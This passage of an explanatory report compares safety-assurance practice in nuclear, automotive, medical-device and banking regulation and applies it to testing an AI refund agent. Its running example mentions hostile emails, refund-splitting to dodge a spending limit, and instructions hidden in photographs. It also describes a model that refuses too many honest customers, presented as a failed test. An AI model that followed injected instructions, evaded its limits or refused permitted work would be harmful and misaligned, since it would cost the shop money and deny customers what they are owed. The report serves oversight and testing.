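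Another limit applies to weak safeguards used in a row. ONR warns its inspectors about multiplying their failure rates, because software systems can share faults that are difficult to detect. Suppose a shop has three software filters, each of which misses one bad refund in ten. Multiplying would suggest that only one in 1,000 gets past all three. For low-integrity systems that respond to the same chain of events, however, ONR generally allows a combined claim of about one failure in ten, the same as for one filter. That may be too harsh on three filters that really are different, but the shop has to show that they are.

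Inspectors expect a nuclear plant that has more than one safety system for a most important safety function, one of which uses a computer, to have another that doesn't. An online shop has to use computers, but it can put the spending limit in ordinary code so that it doesn't rely on the model twice.

### Test results with no version attached

Guerra and Sheridan (2014), in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification*, argue that even systems that need only modest reliability, such as one failure in ten or a hundred demands, benefit from evidence about both the process and the product. Some engineers might accept standards compliance alone for these systems. Guerra and Sheridan work at Adelard, the firm behind the CAE notation, and drew on their assessments for the nuclear industry.

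In one situation, a "smart" instrument (a sensor with software inside) has been on the market for years, but its manufacturer can't produce the development records that a modern standard demands. The manufacturer may have followed the good practice of 20 years ago and since lost the files. An assessor can then fill much of the gap with tests, analysis of the code and users' fault reports.

Another manufacturer has equally thin files because it never worked in an orderly way. The same remedy can fail for its instrument, even if the two instruments look alike at first. If the manufacturer didn't keep track of versions, nobody can connect a good test result to the instrument on sale, and even excellent tests may describe a product that no longer exists. Guerra and Sheridan conclude that even a case that rests entirely on how the product behaves needs at least version control, which engineers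 call configuration management.

They also describe projects in which a plant replaces an old device with a new one meant to do the same job. These swaps are seldom like-for-like, because the new device brings functions and interactions that the old requirements don't cover, and the people involved may see no need to write new ones. A standard requires them to document the connections between the device and the plant, while a hazard analysis identifies how the new device could affect the rest of the system. A vendor that calls a new AI model a drop-in replacement for the old one is also assuming that the swap is like-for-like.

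When nobody can justify a component directly, such as a PC running Windows, Adelard examines how its failure would affect the larger system. The assessor lists the ways the PC could fail, including responding too slowly, traces each failure to a hazard in that system, and checks whether something else would contain it. If nothing would, the engineers change the surrounding design or add a procedure. The method is only for modest reliability targets, typically no better than one failure in ten demands.

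The situations in the paper are composites of several projects, and Adelard sells this kind of assessment, so they can't be used to show how often the combination helps. The point about versions doesn't depend on counting cases, because a test result is evidence about the version tested, and without version control nobody knows which version that was.

The British approach also has critics. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a government-commissioned report, recommended returning safety cases to their original purpose, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists after-the-fact assurance and paperwork among the weaknesses of current practice.

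### How car makers mix the two

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, combines a list of required work with a safety argument. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine the hazard's level, from A to D, with D the most demanding. Unintended full braking on a motorway would rank much higher than a failed reading light. The standard recommends methods for each level, much as IEC 61508 does, and calls for independent review of the most critical work.

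The standard also requires a safety case that draws on the documents from that work. A manufacturer could respond with just a folder of analyses and test reports, with no argument connecting them. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, a collaboration between McMaster University and Toyota, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues tried to derive a reusable argument from the standard. Such a template shows where each required document fits in the argument. If a document does not fit anywhere, it is either unnecessary or serves a purpose that nobody wrote down.

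ISO 26262 assumes that a driver can often step in to prevent harm and that danger comes from faults. An autonomous car has no driver to rely on, and it can cause a crash with every part working because it misread the scene. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is built around a safety case written by the developer. The standard lists many points that the case has to address, including sensor faults, the behaviour of other road users, maintenance and software changes.

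UL 4600 lets the developer choose how to address most points. Some points are mandatory, but the developer can set aside others that don't fit the vehicle by giving a reason. The standard also lists pitfalls, which are arguments that look convincing but have failed before. An assessor independent of the project reviews the result.

UL 4600 requires the developer to explain how the safety case handles each item on the list, and an assessor can reject a bad explanation. On an ordinary checklist, a tick means only that a safeguard exists. The list also helps with the safety case, which can miss hazards its author never thought of, such as a dirty sensor. A list for refund agents could include a question about how the agent behaves when a customer asks for the same money in several parts. That question would have exposed the split-refund problem to an author who had only thought about single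 payments.

UL 4600 also ties claims to measurements on the road, whereas the Nimrod's engineers had no similar check for fuel leaks. The developer chooses indicators and sets a threshold for each. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the corresponding claim is false and the case needs repair, even if no vehicle has crashed.

The car standards offer less proof than their design suggests. UL 4600 doesn't set a required level of safety for cars, and it is too new to have a record like aviation's. A developer can also respond to every prompt in UL 4600 and still get some answers wrong.

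### What carries over to AI agents

In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and Kelly reduced the common ground of software safety standards to four principles, plus one about confidence. Applied to the refund agent, they fit the refund tool much better than the model:

| Principle | Example for the refund agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements address the software's part in each hazard | Staff approve refunds above $200 in total on one order | Well |
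| The requirements keep their intent as engineers turn them into a working design | "Pay only what the returns policy allows" | Well for the tool, poorly for the model |
| Evidence shows that the software meets its requirements | Tests of the limit and of hostile emails | Well for the tool, partly for the model |
| Engineers find and control hazards that the design itself creates | A limit on single refunds leads the agent to split a large one | Well, though the search has no clear end |
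| Confidence in all of this matches the risk | More evidence before the shop raises the limit | Well |

The second principle fails for the model because no engineer designs its behaviour step by step. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, notes that if someone could state the right output for every input, ordinary software could probably do the job. The training data takes the place of a specification. An engineer can trace a line of code in the refund tool to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do that for a number inside the model.

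Both legs of the nuclear approach get weaker as a result. Production excellence depends on settled good practice, and in AI that practice is new and soon out of date. Even full compliance might not help much, because the standard methods catch mistakes between stages of design, and a trained model has no such stages to inspect. For the independent leg, a team can do little except test the model from the outside. Adelard adds that a model may fail on inputs far from any obvious edge case, so good results on two similar inputs are weak evidence that it will handle the inputs between them. Engineers also cannot repair one error in isolation, because retraining can change the model's behaviour everywhere.

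Adelard also doubts that testers can automate tests on a large scale, because a person usually has to judge each answer. This is less of a problem for the refund agent, because a program can compare many payments with the order records and find a wrong card or amount. But a person still has to decide whether a customer's description of a torn jacket counts as a defect under the returns policy.

A safety argument for an agent is still stronger with two legs than with one. The vendor can supply the first leg from its records of how it built and tested the agent. The shop or its insurer can supply the second by attacking the agent in its final form, with the shop's own prompt, limits and tools. The nuclear rule about serious findings applies unchanged, so if the shop's tester finds many faults, the vendor must explain how they got through, and a new round of tests must follow.

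Version control carries over too, but for an agent it has to cover more: the model, the prompt, the tools, their permissions and the text of the returns policy that the agent reads. Adelard says the methods can be much the same as for ordinary software, but a change has different consequences. Any change to the training inputs, even the order of the data, probably means validating the whole model again. A shop that rents its model from a vendor can't see such changes unless the contract makes the vendor announce them. Without that term, the shop, like the buyer of the haphazard instrument, may have good test results for a model it is no longer running.

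Hazard analysis may be the most useful method to borrow from these industries, since it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. The shop can treat the model as Adelard treats a Windows PC, by assuming it will sometimes do the wrong thing, asking what harm would follow, and designing the limit around that harm. For nuclear sites, Adelard similarly judges that no one can currently make an AI component as reliable as conventional software, so the wider system has to tolerate the component's errors or detect them in time to recover.

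ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which nuclear regulators and operators worked through two uses of AI to interpret images and found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. The project was exploratory and did not grant formal approval. ONR noted that the nuclear industry has few examples of AI in operation, particularly in safety-related roles.

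Agents lack operating experience most of all. Aviation has decades of it, while an agent's model may be in use for only a few months. But some agents act far more often than a reactor's protection system, which may hardly ever have to. At a large retailer with 10,000 refund requests a day, an agent gets 30,000 real cases in three days. That is enough to test a claim of one wrong payment in 10,000 if the retailer keeps the agent unchanged, checks where each payment went and waits long enough for customers to complain.

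## What did medical-device regulation learn?

Medical devices have much of the operating history that AI agents lack. Hospitals use the same device models for years, and makers must report injuries and malfunctions, so a regulator can compare a maker's paperwork with what later happened to patients.

### The usual route to market in the United States

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse or the patient programs. To sell a new pump in the US, a company normally compares it with a "predicate", a pump already legally on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent". Under FDA guidance, a new pump that uses different technology must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

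Comparing a new device with an older one, its predicate, spares the maker from proving everything again whenever it changes a battery, but it also lets old faults through. Suppose the predicate pump's screen doesn't make clear whether a nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A new pump with the same screen is no less safe than the old one, but patients can still get the wrong dose.

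Makers often support the comparison by declaring that they conform to standards the FDA recognises. For pumps with software, the main ones are ISO 14971 and IEC 62304.

ISO 14971 covers risk management for all medical devices. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and severe the resulting harm would be, and compares each risk with criteria it set in advance. It then reduces the risks that are too high, judges whether the total remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

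IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical-device software. The maker assigns the software to class A, B or C according to the worst injury it could contribute to, with C for death or serious injury. The classification assumes that the software will fail, so the maker can't get a lower class by arguing that failure is unlikely, though adding a safeguard outside the software can lower the class. Higher classes require more work, and class C requires a detailed design for every unit of code.

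A program can check that every listed hazard has a control and that every control has a test result, but it can't determine whether the list is complete or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk, so the device maker decides. Suppose a pump gives a tenfold overdose once in a million infusions, or about ten times a year at ten million infusions a year. A maker that accepts up to one in 100,000 can accept that risk, while a maker that accepts only one in ten million has to reduce it, and both can conform to the standard.

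### Why the FDA asked for safety cases

From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps, including injuries and deaths, according to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010). Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in those years. In 14 of those recalls, the FDA saw a reasonable probability that the pump would cause serious harm or death.

Some of the reports probably reflected mistakes by users, but the FDA attributed many to poor design and engineering. In one case, a fault called "key bounce" made a pump occasionally register a single press of the zero key as two. A nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100. If the pump then delivered exactly 100, it would pass a test of whether it delivers the programmed rate.

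The FDA had mostly dealt with such problems one at a time, and it conceded that this had not been adequate. The same problems recurred across makers and types of pump, so comparing a pump with an earlier one was also a weak safeguard. In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance for pump makers. It then beta-tested assurance cases, according to FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), and issued the final guidance in December 2014.

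The guidance recommends that makers organise their submission as a safety case, with these parts:

- A claim that the pump is safe for particular users in particular conditions, such as patients at home.
- An analysis of what could cause each of four system hazards: a delivery error, the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injury such as a burn or an air bubble in the blood.
- At least one control for every hazardous situation, with evidence that each control works in the final design.
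- Reasons for the thresholds the maker used to decide that a control was good enough.
- A separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, which the FDA calls a confidence case.

The FDA lists dozens of possible causes of infusion pump hazards, including pets that tamper with a pump at home, warnings so frequent that nurses ignore them, and key bounce, where one key press registers as several. The list works like a checklist built from past failures. In the confidence case, the manufacturer must also explain how it looked for causes that aren't on the list.

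The FDA also uses reports from pumps already on sale to check the arguments. If a maker claims that its battery alarm prevents interrupted treatment, a reviewer can look for reports of dead batteries in similar pumps.

The safety case was a new way to present evidence of substantial equivalence, not a replacement for that standard, and the FDA let manufacturers use other approaches. In 2010 the agency had planned to turn the draft guidance into a binding rule, but the 2014 guidance was only a recommendation.

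#### Did it work?

No published study appears to have measured whether safety cases made infusion pumps safer. A later account, FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, reports that the agency carried out its planned actions, but this doesn't show that fewer patients received the wrong dose.

A study of whether safety cases made pumps safer could compare the recall rates of pumps that went through a safety case with those of similar devices that didn't, over the same years. This would be better than comparing adverse event reports from before and after safety cases were introduced, because other things changed too. In the same initiative, the FDA offered to analyse makers' software code, worked with researchers on a model of safe pump software and gave hospitals more advice. Publicity about faulty pumps may also have led nurses to report more problems.

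The episode is therefore good evidence that recurring design faults got through the ordinary route, but it provides little evidence about whether a structured argument stops them.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries may have received PIP implants, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. The implants carried the CE mark, which a maker needs to sell a medical device in the EU.

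EU law requires a "notified body", an organisation authorised by a member state, to check the maker of a high-risk device before the maker can use the mark. PIP chose and hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It also examined the design file for the implants, which named the approved gel, and certified the design in 2004.

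TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, according to the account of the German proceedings in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). In those years it never examined PIP's business records or ordered a test of an implant. TÜV later told French courts that it had carried out 13 audits, about one a year on average.

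The French courts also heard that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, describes what the purchasing records contained:

| | 2004 |
|---|---|
| Approved gel that PIP bought | None |
| Implants that PIP made and was supposed to fill with it | About 20,000 |

PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but left the figures for the approved gel intact. An auditor could therefore have detected the fraud without finding a forged document, either by comparing two accurate figures or by asking the approved gel's supplier how much it had delivered.

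TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds. Auditors work from samples, and PIP bought many materials, including several other gels from the same supplier. An auditor would have had to pick out the right gel and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. That is a fair defence for missing a small shortfall, but a much weaker one for missing a year with no purchases at all, especially since purchases had already fallen sharply in 2002.

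Injury data might not have exposed the fraud sooner. TÜV cited a report by French authorities that put the rupture rate of PIP's implants at around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers. The authorities noticed an increase only at the end of 2009, and French inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010.

#### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the maker's business records, but must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if it has evidence that a device may not comply. The court also held that the notified body's role is to protect patients, but left the conditions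 for compensation to national law.

If a certifier has to act only once it has evidence, it can have an incentive not to look for any. The French judgment weakens that incentive by treating the mismatch between gel purchases and implants as evidence TÜV already had, because its auditors had checked the purchasing records. The court upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control and vigilance. It sent the question of damages back to a lower court because the earlier judgment had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began.

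A second case decided the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), addressed the auditors' conduct. They had repeatedly found serious problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The auditors' company had also grown steadily closer to PIP. The lower court found that an unannounced visit in September 2006 would have revealed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

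The EU's current device regulation, adopted in 2017, requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test product samples. Five years is a long gap, but manufacturers can no longer count on advance notice of every visit.

The shop could make the kind of comparison that TÜV's auditors missed by having a program check the refunds in the agent's log against the payment firm's statement every week. If the log shows 900 refunds and the firm paid 1,000 refunds, something is wrong even if every entry in the log is correct.

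### England's clinical safety cases

In England, health software needs a safety case from its maker, under the standard DCB0129, and another from the organisation that uses it, under DCB0160. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report among the maker's evidence. The maker and the user organisation must each appoint a registered health or care professional as clinical safety officer to sign off the system as safe to use.

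The split makes sense because the two organisations know different things. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the medical notes. Its maker can measure how often it drops the word "not" from a sentence about allergies, but only the hospital can find out whether its doctors read the drafts before approving them.

#### Compliance

The first versions of the standards date from 2009, and thousands of people have since trained as clinical safety officers, but compliance still seems patchy. In NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, 11 focus groups held in 2025 consistently said that current ways of securing compliance were insufficient, and they wanted better tracking and clearer consequences. NHS England also reported concern that hospitals regularly use some old systems without following the standards properly. In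 January 2025, a council of clinical safety officers warned that past failures to comply could put patients at risk, according to a news summary in MediFormatica's *DCB0160 standard*.

The review gives no compliance rate, and focus groups can't provide one because the participants already work with the standards. As with surgical checklists, even a high rate would not show how well people use the documents.

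Health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, which leaves room to depart from them. Since July 2025, the government has had the power to issue information standards that health bodies must comply with, and a further change in February 2026 made it possible to bind IT suppliers too. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

#### AI scribes and the revision

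NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current standards, last updated in 2018, do not adequately address AI, including the voice technology behind scribes. From 29 June to 11 September 2026, NHS England consulted the public on whether the guidance should cover AI-enabled technology and whether riskier products should face more requirements. It did not ask about agents separately, although an agent that books appointments or orders tests could cause harm that a scribe can't.

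For old systems that never had a proper safety case, one option was to justify them retrospectively as "proven in-use". This would save hospitals a lot of work, and years of records can be good evidence. But the Nimrod's engineers also relied on years of use. A hospital would first need to show that staff would have noticed and reported the software's mistakes.

### Approving changes before they happen

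A maker that improves the AI in a medical device may need a new FDA submission for each significant change. A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these submissions. The maker describes future changes and the tests each must pass in its original application, and the FDA reviews both together. The maker can then introduce those changes without another application. Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* dates the first final guidance on such plans for AI to December 2024. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

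Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes; the maker's method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still trigger a new submission, so it matters which changes the plan covers.

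The shop and its insurer could agree on a plan like this for replacing the refund agent's model:

- Planned change: The vendor replaces the model with a newer version. The prompt, tools, spending limits and languages stay the same, and the model still reads only text.
- Method: The shop runs the new model on a copy of the system that can't pay anyone. If the model passes four tests, it handles 5% of live requests for two weeks before it takes over the rest.
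- Impact assessment: The new model may fall for different tricks or read the returns policy differently. The refund tool still limits the loss on each order, because its code doesn't change.

Suppose the vendor releases a new model in March and the shop gets these invented results:

| Test | Most failures the plan allows | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 past requests: payments to the wrong person | 0 | 0 |
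| 1,000 hostile emails, half of them new to the vendor: refunds | 0 | 0 |
| 200 attempts to split a large refund: orders paid more than $200 without approval | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 valid requests: refusals | 60 | 81 |

The new model resists attacks but turns away too many honest customers, perhaps because it is more likely to refuse anyone. Its refusal rate is 81 ÷ 2,000, or about 4%, which is above the 3% limit. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, since the whole 95% confidence interval, from about 3.2% to 4.9%, is above the limit. Under the plan, the shop keeps the old model.

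The vendor might suggest adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to give customers the benefit of the doubt. That could fix the refusals but could also make the model easier to fool. The plan was written for a fixed prompt, so the insurer has to review this change separately. A broader plan could have covered it, but the insurer would have approved a wider range of agents it had never seen.

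The plan covers only models that read text, because none of its four tests includes instructions hidden in photographs. If the new model can also read pictures, the shop has to block attachments or ask for a new review.

Device makers usually decide when their updates go out, but the shop rents its model, and the vendor could switch off the old version the day it releases the new one. The plan works only if the contract requires the vendor to keep the old model available until the new one has passed.

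## What did banks learn from managing model risk?

Banks also replace old models with new ones. They use models to estimate whether borrowers will repay, what a bond is worth and how much a group of traders could lose by tomorrow. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on checking such models. The guidance, usually called SR 11-7, stayed in place for 15 years.

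The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. An expert's opinion could be an input as long as the output was a number. A program that scores refund requests for fraud would be a model, but the refund agent probably wouldn't be, because it mostly produces actions. The guidance also called for a rigorous control process for methods outside the definition.

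Model risk is the potential for harm when people base decisions on a wrong model or misuse a sound one. For example, a fraud score that works well for electronics may be useless for clothing, where honest customers return far more of what they buy.

### An argument inside a compliance regime

SR 11-7 divides the validation of a model into three parts. Suppose a bank has a model that estimates each borrower's chance of default, meaning failure to repay:

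- Conceptual soundness: Reviewers examine the design and the evidence for it. They might ask why the model uses income and missed payments but ignores the borrower's other debts.
- Ongoing monitoring: Reviewers check that the model still works as intended when products, customers or markets change. If the bank built it with data on salaried workers and now lends to the self-employed, someone has to show that it works for them too.
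- Outcomes analysis: Reviewers compare the estimates with what happened. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 of them should default.

Software can do much of the monitoring and outcomes analysis, but to show conceptual soundness, the bank has to argue that the model's design should produce good estimates, and a reviewer has to judge the argument. The guidance also called for documentation that would let people unfamiliar with the model understand its limitations and key assumptions. A safety case has to supply much the same information.

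The guidance's main principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get changes made. It depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally not have built the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They need to understand the model well enough to criticise it, and to have enough standing that managers act on their findings. The adviser on the Nimrod safety case was formally independent but approved the work without reading the reports.

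A tester's influence is easy to overlook. A competent, independent tester might discover that the refund agent splits large refunds, report it to a junior employee at the vendor and never hear back, leaving the agent no safer than before.

SR 11-7 also had requirements that suit a checklist, such as an inventory of models and a review of each model at least once a year. An examiner can quickly see whether a review is on file, but has to read it to know whether anyone challenged the model. According to the guidance, one sign of a review's quality is what the bank did about the problems reviewers raised. If a team has reviewed forty models and changed none of them, the reviews may be weak, unless the models are unusually good.

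### A mechanical check with known error rates

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, requires a kind of outcomes analysis called a back-test from banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Capital is the bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything.

The back-test uses value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank's trading should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

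1. The model produces a VaR for the next day, for example $10 million.
2. The next day, the bank calculates its actual trading result. It also calculates the result it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged.
3. A loss of more than $10 million is an exception. The bank counts exceptions separately for the two kinds of result and uses the larger count.
4. The supervisor looks at the count over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

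A correct model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is:

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%.

The same formula applies to faulty models. If the true loss stays within the VaR on only 98% of days, exceptions happen twice as often as they should. The first three columns below come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a pass, calculated with a correct model in place of a safe agent.

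| Days on which losses really stay within the VaR | Four or fewer exceptions (pass) | Five or more exceptions | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | – |
| 98% | 43.9% | 56.1% | 2.0 |
| 97% | 12.8% | 87.2% | 7.0 |
| 96% | 2.7% | 97.3% | 33 |

A pass is therefore strong evidence that a model is not badly wrong, but only weak evidence that it is not slightly wrong. A stricter threshold would catch more bad models but also reject more correct ones. If supervisors rejected every model with even one exception, they would reject 92% of correct models.

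The Basel Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so it created three zones:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The multiplier scales the capital requirement calculated from the model's results. A fifth exception raises the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70, or about 13%. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR holds on only 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, raising a 98% VaR by about 13% gives a 99% VaR, so the penalty is roughly the size of the apparent error.

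In the amber zone, where the number of exceptions is inconclusive, supervisors should encourage a bank to argue its case by presenting more information about its model before they act. The bank has to document and explain every exception, whichever zone the bank is in. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may forbid the use of the model.

#### Why the back-test is informative

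The bank commits to a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, and its trading results then show whether the forecast held. That leaves much less room for a favourable interpretation than a written self-assessment does. The rules also remove some ways of hiding a bad result. If the bank can't produce the trading result or the VaR for a day, that day counts against it as an exception. The bank must also exclude fees from its results, because steady fee income could hide trading losses.

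Supervisors also know the error rates in advance, so they can tell how much a pass or a failure is worth.

#### Where it is weak

The exception count does not reflect the size of each loss. With a VaR of $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million each count as one exception. A bank could therefore stay in the green zone for a year in which its losses nearly ruined it.

The formula also assumes that days are independent, but bad days in financial markets tend to cluster. A faulty model may have no exceptions in a calm year and ten in one terrible month. SR 11-7 warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times, which is also when a back-test is least likely to reveal the problem.

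A bank-wide count of exceptions can hide one reckless group of traders, because profits elsewhere offset their losses, so the current rules also test each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year can no longer use the model to calculate its capital requirement. This limit is lenient, since a desk whose VaR holds on only 95% of days would have a 52% chance of staying within it, although a second limit, based on a 97.5% VaR, might catch the desk.

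Lack of time is the biggest obstacle to copying this test for AI agents. Suppose the shop forecasts that wrongful refunds will exceed $1,000 on only 1% of days, and the vendor replaces the model after 60 days. If the forecast is correct, there is a 55% chance of no exceptions in that period. If refunds actually exceed the limit on 2% of days, the chance is still 30%. A clean record is therefore only about 1.8 times as likely under the correct forecast as under the wrong one. The shop would learn more by checking individual refunds, because it makes many every day.

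### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare cash. The office had traded very large amounts of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man who made the trades the "London Whale".

In January 2012 the office was over its VaR limit. The bank then switched to a new VaR model, and the office's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The office was back within its limit without having sold anything, and the traders then added to their positions. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told senators that the new model "did effectively increase the amount of risk this unit was able to take", as Treasury &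 Risk (2012) reported. In mid-April he still did not know that the model might have contributed to the problem. The bank later went back to the old model.

JPMorgan's own task force blamed a series of operational errors in the new model for masking the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. Staff ran the model on spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Suppose a rate rises from 4% to 6%:

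- Correct formula: (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.40
- Formula in the spreadsheet: (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.20

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out half as large as it should have, which lowered the estimated volatility and the VaR.

The model had passed an internal review, but the task force found that the reviewers had required only limited back-testing. It also found signs that they had rushed because the office wanted to end its breach of the limit, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, and the bank had a separate review team, as the guidance recommended. But the people who wanted the lower number seem to have had more influence than the reviewers.

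A simple back-test would probably have exposed an error this large. If losses follow a normal distribution and the old VaR was right, losses exceed half that VaR on about 12% of days. That is 31 exceptions in 250 days instead of 2.5, and the fifth would come after about 41 trading days. The bank could also have tested the model on the previous year's data before approving it. Demos, an advocacy group very critical of the bank, wrote that best practice is to run a new model alongside the old one for several months, and that JPMorgan did not. Part of the fall in VaR may have been legitimate, because the old model could have overstated the risk, but a parallel run would have helped to separate that correction from the error.

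The model explains only part of the loss. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that Senate investigators also found that traders hid losses and ignored risk limits, and that executives missed numerous warnings. Their report criticised the OCC, the bank's regulator, for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades. Managers who ignored other limits might have ignored a correct VaR too.

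Still, the reviewers had reason to suspect the new model before examining it, because it removed a breach that was causing trouble for the people who proposed the model. The shop could face a similar choice if its fraud monitor stops the refund agent several times a day and the vendor offers a monitor that raises fewer alarms. The shop should run both monitors on the same requests and examine those that only the old one stopped.

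### German banks and their own estimates of risk

The Whale case involved one bank and one badly built model. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) studied what happened when many banks gained a reason to report low risk.

International rules introduced in the 2000s let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need for loans. The model's estimates determine a loan's risk weight, and a lower weight means less capital. At a capital requirement of 8%, a bank needs €80,000 of capital for a €1 million loan with a risk weight of 100%. If the model lowers the weight to 60%, the bank needs only €48,000 and can use the other €32,000 to lend more.

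German banks moved to the new system in stages. For a time, some loans came under banks' own models while others stayed under the older approach with fixed weights. Behn and colleagues had data on individual loans, so they could compare the two groups under the same economic conditions. They found that:

- The banks' estimates were too low. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted.
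- Loans made under the model-based approach had higher default rates and higher loss rates than the others, but significantly lower risk weights.
- Banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the model-based approach, as Behn and colleagues also reported.

Banks usually charge higher interest rates when they expect more risk, so the people who priced these loans seem to have expected more risk than the figures sent to the regulator showed.

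A recession could make even models built in good faith underpredict defaults, but it would not by itself explain why the loans with lower reported risk did worse than the others. In the version published in 2022, Behn and colleagues also found that banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it. Honest mistakes would be unlikely to follow the banks' incentives. The results don't show whether anyone deliberately falsified a model, because a bank can also underreport by choosing among several defensible methods and repeatedly picking the one that gives the lowest risk estimate.

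This kind of bias is hard to see in a single bank. Suppose a model predicts that 15 of 1,000 borrowers will default, but the true rate is half a percentage point higher and 20 do. Even if the model were correct and borrowers defaulted independently, 20 or more would default about 12% of the time by chance. In practice, a weak economy hurts many borrowers at once, so an excess is even easier to explain without blaming the model. The researchers could detect the bias because they saw many banks whose estimates were wrong in the same direction.

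In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than making rules more complex. Their data give this some support, since the loans under the simpler approach defaulted less often. But banks can exploit simple rules too. If every company loan has the same weight, a bank can earn more by lending to the riskiest companies at high interest rates.

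An insurer would create the same incentive if it based the refund agent's premium on the shop's own estimate of how often the agent pays the wrong person. It could reduce the problem by comparing all its clients' estimates with their later claims. If most of the estimates were too low, the insurer has found a bias that no single client's record would have shown.

### What the 2026 guidance changed

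On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the three parts of validation. It also keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing to bring about change. Most of the fixed routines have gone or become more flexible:

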